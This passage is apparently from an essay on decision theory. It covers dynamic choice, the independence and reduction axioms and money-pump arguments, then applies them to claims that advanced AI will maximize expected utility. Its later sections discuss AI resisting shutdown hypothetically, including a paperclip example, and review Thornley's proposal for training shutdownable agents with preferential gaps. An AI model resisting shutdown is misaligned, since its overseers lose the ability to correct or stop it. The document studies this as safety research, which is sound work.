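The sophisticated chooser avoids this mistake but gives up the lottery it most wanted. Etchart-Vincent explains the difference with Hammond's example of a potential addict, who can abstain from alcohol but cannot stop after starting. The addict would most like to drink for a while and then stop. A naive addict starts drinking with that intention and never stops. A sophisticated addict sees that the plan will fail, rules it out, and abstains, which is the better of the two remaining options.

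Nobody would call the second addict irrational for abstaining, because it is the best choice available given what would happen after the first drink. The same reasoning applies to the sophisticated chooser in the delayed choice. If it knows that it will take the £8 on surviving, a plan to gamble is not a real option, and planning around the change of mind is accurate forecasting. Thoma attributes a similar defence to the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, who holds that agents like this do nothing wrong because the better course is not available to them.

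On this defence, the agent has an option in the commitment problem that it lacks in the delayed choice. Timing independence requires the agent to choose as if the two problems were the same, which is reasonable only if it can rely on its later self.

Still, the addict has an excuse that the common ratio agent lacks, because alcohol changes the addict's preferences. The common ratio agent ranks lotteries the same way throughout, and those same preferences prevent it from carrying out its favourite plan. The philosopher Brian Hedden has defended agents in this position by comparing the successive stages of one person's life to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who can each choose rationally and still end up with a result that is worse for both. Gustafsson answers that the players do badly because they want different things, whereas the stages of an agent with constant preferences want the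 same thing and should be able to coordinate.

This answer works better against cyclic preferences than against violations of independence. The common ratio agent has a constant ranking of lotteries but applies it to different lotteries at different times. At the start, it compares the lotteries that the whole tree offers and wants its later self to gamble. At the choice node, it compares only the options that remain and wants the £8. Hedden's comparison has some force here because the agent changes its mind about what to do at the node even though its ranking stays the same.

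A sophisticated chooser who plans around a foreseen change of mind is responding correctly to its own future behaviour, so the planning is not itself irrational. Any irrationality must lie in the preferences that cause the conflict. To show that those preferences are irrational, a critic would have to explain why the agent's ranking at the start should prevail over its ranking at the later choice node.

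Another reason to doubt timing independence applies even to people who maximize expected utility. Someone unsure of their future tastes has reason to decide later, because waiting lets them act on what they learn about themselves. Hey and Paradiso suggest this as one explanation of their results, along with a liking for putting decisions off. So the principle is plausible only for an agent that already knows how it will evaluate its options.

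Forty students at York bid for the right to play various problems, although the reported test statistics correspond to 20 bids per problem. In one problem, a player had a 30% chance of reaching a choice between £4 and an 80% chance of £12. The mean bid was £4.51 when players could choose on reaching that point, but only £2.42 when they had to choose at the start. The mean bid for the single-draw version was £3.92, which did not differ significantly from £4.51. Two other sets of problems showed the same pattern.

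If the drop from £4.51 to £2.42 is evidence against timing independence, the rise from £2.42 to £3.92 is equally good evidence against reduction. The high bids are also a reason for caution. The best plan in this problem pays £2.88 on average, far less than the mean bid for the sequential version. In another problem, the best plan was worth £2.40 on average and the mean bid was £7.77. Some students may have misunderstood the auction or enjoyed winning it. A bid also measures how much someone wants to play a problem, which may not reveal what they would choose in it.

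Cubitt and colleagues tested choices directly in a 1998 experiment, using real money and a design that presupposed none of the principles. They found that people violated timing independence. Starmer, one of the experimenters, calls the result surprising because nearly every model of dynamic choice assumes this principle, including those that reject independence. The only exception he knew of was Karni and Safra's model.

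Later evidence is mixed. *Dynamic Choice Independence and Emotions* reports an experiment in which people divided real money between a safe and a risky project while facing a separate risk of losing everything. The experimenters varied whether this risk was resolved before or after the investment decision, and found support for timing independence. But participants did not ignore the separate risk, whereas many earlier subjects had seemed to. *When Allais meets Ulysses* may help explain such disagreements, since it reports that violations of dynamic consistency, in the wide sense that includes timing independence, depend heavily on the size of the probabilities. An experiment that uses only one set of probabilities may therefore be a poor guide to how people behave when the probabilities are different.

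### Reduction

Reduction seems almost like arithmetic. If the agent cares only about which prize it gets, the number of draws should make no difference.

In 1990 Segal showed how much depends on this step. He considered compound independence, which applies the independence axiom only to lotteries that remain in two stages. If an agent prefers A to B, it must also prefer a first draw that gives A with probability q, and otherwise C, to the same draw with B in place of A. In the five problems, compound independence links the simple choice directly to the commitment, so it has the same effect as separability, dynamic consistency and timing independence combined.

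Segal found that reduction and compound independence are each compatible with any preferences over simple, one-stage lotteries. Together with continuity, however, they imply expected utility. (He takes it for granted that preferences satisfy the ordering axiom.) A sketch of the reasoning has three parts:

- Take any ranking of one-stage lotteries and evaluate each two-stage lottery by multiplying out its probabilities. The agent satisfies reduction, and its original ranking is unchanged.
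- Alternatively, replace each second-stage lottery with the sure amount that the agent finds equally good, and then evaluate the one-stage lottery that results. If the agent always prefers a better prize in place of a worse one, it satisfies compound independence, and its original ranking is again unchanged.
- If both conditions hold, a preference for A over B carries over to the two-stage lotteries by compound independence, and from there to the one-stage mixtures by reduction. This gives the ordinary independence axiom, and ordering and continuity supply the rest.

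The agent from the earlier example, which marks every risky lottery down by a tenth, illustrates the second method. In the commitment problem, it replaces the 80% chance of £14 with a sure amount worth 0.72, then values a 25% chance of that amount at 0.25 × 0.72 × 0.9 = 0.162. It values a 25% chance of £8 at 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.169, so it commits to the safe option. In the one-stage choice, it applies the discount only once to the 20% chance of £14, which is then worth 0.18, so it chooses the risky option instead.

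The agent never abandons a plan and never needs to bind itself, which may be why Etchart-Vincent credits this way of giving up expected utility with "normative immunity". But the agent applies its discount for risk at each stage, so it values the same 20% chance of £14 at 0.18 in one draw and 0.162 in two. The difference is easy to understand if the stages are months apart and the agent dreads the wait, because a full description of the outcomes would then include the wait. It is much harder to justify when the draws are seconds apart.

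People violate reduction, and Etchart-Vincent says they do so often. She thinks theorists have still paid little attention to models without it because calculating in decision trees is awkward when probabilities cannot simply be multiplied. This practical objection has no bearing on whether an agent that cares about the number of draws is irrational.

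## What follows for the claim that advanced AI must maximize expected utility

Economists and philosophers have mostly used these principles to judge whether people choose rationally. AI safety researchers have used a similar argument to predict that an advanced AI system will act as an expected-utility maximizer. They argue that an agent that chose in any other way would be open to exploitation. Steve Omohundro made an argument of this kind in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed it. The prediction matters because many researchers expect such maximizers to acquire resources and resist being shut down.

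The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, divides the argument into three premises and rejects them all:

- Exploitability: for each of the four axioms, an agent that violates it would accept some series of trades that leaves it with a guaranteed loss.
- Avoidance: advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way.
- Informativeness: knowing that an AI acts as an expected-utility maximizer helps us predict what it will do.

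Exploitability and avoidance imply that advanced AI will satisfy the axioms, and informativeness makes that conclusion worth having. Bales accepts that money pumps exist against agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, and he objects to exploitability only for continuity. But the case for independence depends on how an agent handles its own future choices, and agents that keep the common ratio pattern differ in what they would pay.

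### What each agent would pay

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson counts an agent as money-pumped only if it knew the whole decision problem in advance. Losing to someone with better information doesn't necessarily mean anything is wrong with the agent's preferences.

Suppose the common ratio agent holds a ticket that pays £8 if the agent survives the 75% risk. Before the draw, a trader offers to charge a penny to swap this ticket for one that gives an 80% chance of £14 on survival. If the agent accepts and survives, the trader will offer to swap the tickets back for another penny. The agent knows all this, and its preferences are strong enough to outweigh a penny.

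The naive chooser pays for the exchange because it prefers a 20% chance of £14 to a 25% chance of £8. If it survives the draw, it prefers the £8 and pays again to switch back. It ends up with its original chance of £8, having paid one penny if it loses the draw and two if it survives. The sophisticated chooser foresees the second exchange and declines the first. The resolute chooser pays one penny and keeps the new ticket, which is an ordinary purchase because this tree gives it no free way to get the lottery it prefers.

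The sophisticated chooser loses money to a different offer. Suppose the agent holds no ticket and faces the delayed choice, free to pick either option if it survives the draw. Before the draw, the trader offers to bind it to the gamble for a penny. The sophisticated chooser knows that it will otherwise take the £8, so it pays. It now has a 20% chance of £14, minus a penny. It could have had the same lottery for free by declining the offer and choosing the gamble if it survived, as the resolute chooser does.

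Kendiukhov's *On The Independence Axiom* originally described sophisticated choosers as immune to money pumps. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in a comment that an agent is money-pumped if it pays for something it could have had for free, and Kendiukhov added a correction. A defender of sophisticated choosers can still answer that the free plan was never available to an agent that could not rely on itself to gamble. In reply to a similar objection, Gustafsson says that the agent's own preferences make the better plan unavailable, and that the argument is directed at those preferences rather than at the purchase.

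The agent's prediction about itself also needs support. Gustafsson doubts that rational agents must keep trusting their own rationality after choosing irrationally, so he prefers trees in which the recommended move leaves no further choices. The binding offer has this form, because an agent that buys it has nothing more to decide.

However, the sophisticated chooser pays only once, and no more than the better lottery is worth to it. Another commenter on Kendiukhov's post described a trader who takes everything the agent has by changing the terms after each payment. This works only if the agent is wrong every time about what will happen next, and an expected-utility maximizer with the same false beliefs would lose money too.

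It is harder to show that an agent loses anything if it rejects reduction. The stage-by-stage agent would choose the £8 even if it could commit in advance, so it would not pay to be bound to the gamble. But it values a single draw with a 20% chance of £14 more highly than either option in the delayed choice, so it would pay a penny to have that draw instead. Judged by final probabilities alone, it has paid for a lottery it could have had for free, but by its own preferences it has bought something better. The trader cannot repeat the sale, because the agent will not go back to two draws without compensation.

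Gustafsson's framework excludes the stage-by-stage agent because he defines the objects of preference as probability distributions over final outcomes, which makes two lotteries with the same final probabilities identical. His case for independence also relies on transitivity, and he assumes separability until he defends it against resolute choice. Money pumps therefore give the sophisticated chooser a reason to change, but they work against the resolute chooser only if separability holds, and against the stage-by-stage agent only if reduction holds.

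### The two-premise version

In *On The Independence Axiom*, Kendiukhov attributes to Hammond a shorter argument that dynamic consistency and consequentialism together imply independence. Here "consequentialism" means only separability, and "dynamic consistency" has its narrow sense. Kendiukhov accepts the implication but avoids independence by giving up separability.

Cubitt's longer list shows that the two premises alone do not imply independence, because the argument also needs timing independence and reduction. Kendiukhov gives a counterexample in his reply to a reader's question. He writes that the sophisticated chooser satisfies both premises, since it plans only what it will do and considers only the options that remain. But it still shows the common ratio pattern, which violates independence.

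Dynamic consistency in the wide sense, which includes timing independence, rules out the sophisticated chooser. But the stage-by-stage agent still satisfies both premises and violates independence. Reduction is easy to overlook because most people multiply the probabilities without noticing that they have assumed anything. One commenter defends independence as merely multiplying out nested lotteries, but that is reduction, which does not imply independence by itself.

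A system that doesn't maximize expected utility need not break its plans or let past risks influence it. It could instead value the ability to commit itself, or care how many stages a lottery has. Because of the omission, anyone who relies on the two-premise version to predict AI behavior will overlook these two possibilities.

### Updateless agents

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in decision theory, questions separability in a 2022 comment that Kendiukhov quotes. He says every argument for utility theory that he knows of assumes that an agent, on observing something, stops caring about the possible worlds where it would have observed something else. Updateless decision theory drops this assumption. An updateless agent finds the best policy covering every observation it might make, and follows that policy whatever it observes.

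In the delayed choice, an updateless agent with common ratio preferences would gamble after surviving, as the resolute chooser does. But it would not need to have planned beforehand, because it can work out the best policy at any time. It therefore avoids one awkward feature of resolute choice, which gives special authority to the moment when the agent happened to plan.

The usual reason for being updateless comes from cases where someone predicts the agent's behaviour. In one such case, a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and will help only if the driver expects the traveller to pay after they reach the city. A traveller who considers only what is still possible will see no reason to pay after arriving. The driver foresees this and leaves. One commenter on Kendiukhov's post concludes that an agent that reasons like this traveller would change itself if it could.

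This is a real disadvantage of separability, but it arises because the rescue depends on what the agent would do later. In the delayed choice, the chance of survival is 25% whatever the agent would do, so the rescue case does little to justify the common ratio agent's choices. An updateless agent can also satisfy independence, because, as another commenter points out, it can rank its policies by expected utility. Garrabrant's argument removes a reason to expect AI to satisfy independence, but it doesn't give a reason to expect AI to violate it.

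### Completeness and the missing theorems

Even if an argument for independence succeeded, the ordering axiom would still need separate support. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley, writing as EJT, examined the results that AI safety writers had cited for the whole claim. He found none proving that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse, by its own preferences, than another available one.

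The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage connect axioms with expected utility, but they do not concern losses. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses from bets, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem is about inferior policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley adds that money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they depend on assumptions about how agents behave.

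His main target is completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. If it still has no preference, it has a preferential gap, which violates completeness.

An agent with a gap in its preferences can lose money. Suppose the agent starts with the egg and a dollar, and can either keep them or move on to a choice between the album and the egg alone. It may move on, because it has no preference between the egg with the dollar and the album. It may then take the egg, because it has no preference between the album and the egg alone, and so lose a dollar for nothing.

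Thornley's remedy is a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one the agent has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, the agent must take the album. He argues that this policy protects the agent from every money pump for completeness. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee its later choices, the policy also never makes it act against a strict preference.

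The policy violates separability, because an agent offered the album or the egg with no history could take either. But the violation is much milder than the resolute chooser's, who must gamble where they would take the £8 if that choice were the whole problem, whereas Thornley's agent only settles a choice that its preferences left open. So Thornley's remedy does not carry over to independence. It does affect Gustafsson's argument for independence, because, as Thornley notes, Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness.

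Several replies dispute Thornley's title. One critic says that any theorem deriving a property of an agent from consistency principles is a coherence theorem, and doubts that the writers Thornley cites ever claimed that all advanced AI must maximize expected utility. Thornley answers that he is denying a weaker claim, that every agent that does not maximize expected utility would choose an inferior strategy in some situation. His agent with incomplete preferences is a counterexample to that claim.

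A more substantial reply is that an agent following the policy may come to look as if it has complete preferences. Once it has made many choices and remembers them, an observer may be able to describe its behaviour with a utility function, and, according to this reply, decision theory concerns only behaviour. Thornley responds that we can't draw conclusions from behaviour until we say what the preferences are about. An agent that pays to trade vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but not if it cares about sequences of trades.

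Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model what an AI does. The disagreement is partly about what the model is for. A utility function fitted afterwards may describe the agent's past choices well, but nobody could have used it beforehand to predict which option the agent would take when its preferences did not rank the options.

### Incomplete preferences by design

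Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes using such gaps to build AI agents that do not resist shutdown. He calls a possible life of the agent a trajectory, whose length is the time until shutdown. Developers would train the agent to have preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths.

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X, and lacks a preference if it picks at random. It has a gap in its preferences between X and Y if it picks at random between them, and also between X and an improved version of Y, but always picks the improved version over Y. This agent's preferences are incomplete under Thornley's definition and would be complete but not transitive under Hammond's, so they violate the ordering axiom on either definition.

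Suppose the agent wants only to make paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90% chance of an early shutdown after making one paperclip and a 10% chance of a late shutdown after making three. Resisting reduces its output by one paperclip but reverses the odds, giving it a 10% chance of making none and a 90% chance of making two. Allowing shutdown yields 1.2 paperclips on average and resisting yields 1.8, so an agent that maximized expected paperclips would resist.

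Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each possible length of time before shutdown. Allowing shutdown gives one paperclip instead of none if shutdown comes early, and three instead of two if it comes late, so the agent allows it. More generally, Thornley proves that under some further conditions the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between lengths.

That result leaves many choices undecided, so Thornley adds a fuller rule. For each possible trajectory length, the agent calculates an option's expected utility given that length, then adds up the results without weighting them by how likely each length is. Among lotteries over trajectories of a single length, the agent's preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Across lengths, Thornley assumes only a weakened form of independence.

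The full axiom can fail. If each paperclip counts equally at either length, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2. Now mix each option with an even chance of a lottery C, which produces no paperclips and makes early and late shutdown equally likely:

| Option, mixed equally with C | Average if shutdown is early | Average if shutdown is late | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.45 / 0.70 ≈ 0.64 | 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.50 | 1.14 |
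| Resist | 0 / 0.30 = 0 | 0.90 / 0.70 ≈ 1.29 | 1.29 |

The ranking has reversed, because late shutdown is now evidence about whether the agent got C. If the chance of C came before the choice, the agent would prefer at the start to resist shutdown later, but would prefer to allow it on reaching the choice. The common ratio agent faces the same conflict in the delayed choice.

Thornley relies on resolute choice to protect these agents from money pumps. Whether resolute choice is rational hardly matters to him, since developers only need to be able to train agents that stick to their plans. But the kind of commitment matters, because in this example an agent that stuck to its initial plan would resist shutdown. An agent can keep its gaps and avoid money pumps by refusing options worse than those it has already rejected, without having to carry out every plan it once preferred.

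Thornley discusses related cases where an agent treats surviving longer as evidence about how well it can pursue its goals. He expects these cases to cause little trouble in practice, partly because agents that did resist shutdown would put very little effort into it. He also reports that the training method works well in simple reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error.

### Whether AI would avoid exploitation

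Bales's own objection to the exploitability premise concerns an agent that violates continuity by refusing to accept any risk of some terrible outcome, however small. It would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk, a 1% risk or a 0.01% risk. The agent gets a real reduction in risk each time, so paying is not a guaranteed loss, though it may look excessive. Bales suggests one could drop continuity, or keep it only to simplify the model.

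There is a reasonable case for the avoidance premise, since developers will put great effort into making AI competent and being exploitable seems to be a form of incompetence. Bales replies that competition does not always remove exploitable preferences. The boards of successful companies still decide by majority vote, even though this can produce cycles like those of the committee described earlier.

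An agent with an exploitable preference loses nothing by it unless someone knows about it, wants to take advantage of it and can offer the right trades. That person usually has easier methods, such as fraud, threats or superior knowledge of the stock market, which also work on expected-utility maximizers. Satisfying the axioms also takes effort that developers could put into other abilities, and exact maximization is computationally intractable when an agent distinguishes many possible states of the world.

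Bales also considers an AI that designs its own successor. If the first system has cyclic preferences, a successor with transitive ones must lack at least one of them, and will sometimes pay for things the first system does not want. Similarly, a common ratio agent, whose preferences violate independence, could build an expected-utility maximizer only if the successor lacked either the preference for the sure £8 or the one for the 20% chance of £14. The agent could avoid the possible loss of a penny only by building a successor that sometimes chooses against the agent's wishes.

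Bales therefore accepts only a weaker form of the premise. Pressure to avoid exploitation will probably push AI towards expected-utility maximization, especially in situations it meets often or where people could easily exploit it. This seems right for the naive chooser, which a trader can exploit with two simple offers. The pressure on the sophisticated chooser is weaker, and a trader cannot exploit a resolute chooser that keeps to its plans.

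### Outcomes, histories and trees that may not exist

According to Bales, the prediction is uninformative because any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, an agent that pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple could be maximizing utility rather than being exploited, if it most wants a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three. The prediction is informative only if we can limit what the AI might care about. To do this, Bales suggests studying current training techniques or assuming that the AI's goals will be fairly simple. Either approach requires knowledge of the AI's goals that the original argument seemed to make unnecessary.

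To limit how finely outcomes are distinguished, Gustafsson counts two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them. This rule may suit a theory of rationality, but it does not help much in predicting what an AI will do, because an AI may care about a distinction whether or not it is rational to do so.

In *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, Schwarz questions whether all the trees in Hammond's argument are possible. If an agent may care about anything, outcomes must include everything it cares about, perhaps even its own past choices. But the arguments for the axioms need the same outcome to appear in different places. Suppose an AI minds getting nothing after turning down a sure £8. That outcome can occur in the simple choice but not in the one-stage choice, where nobody offers a sure £8, so the second half of the independence comparison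 does not exist. Hammond's domain of all finite trees includes that second half only because he assumes that any outcome can appear anywhere in a tree.

Schwarz suggests repairing the argument by considering an agent that cares only about money, so that all the necessary decision trees exist. If a decision rule makes this agent lose money avoidably, the rule is bad for pursuing money, so it cannot be the correct general rule for acting on one's desires. If only expected-utility maximization passes this test for monetary lotteries, it is plausibly the simplest candidate for the general rule.

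He presents this as a sketch, and its last step assumes that a single rule is correct for every agent, whatever it wants. That may be a fair assumption about rationality, but it is much riskier for AI systems, because training could give them one way of choosing when money is at stake and another when they care about how they came to face the choice.
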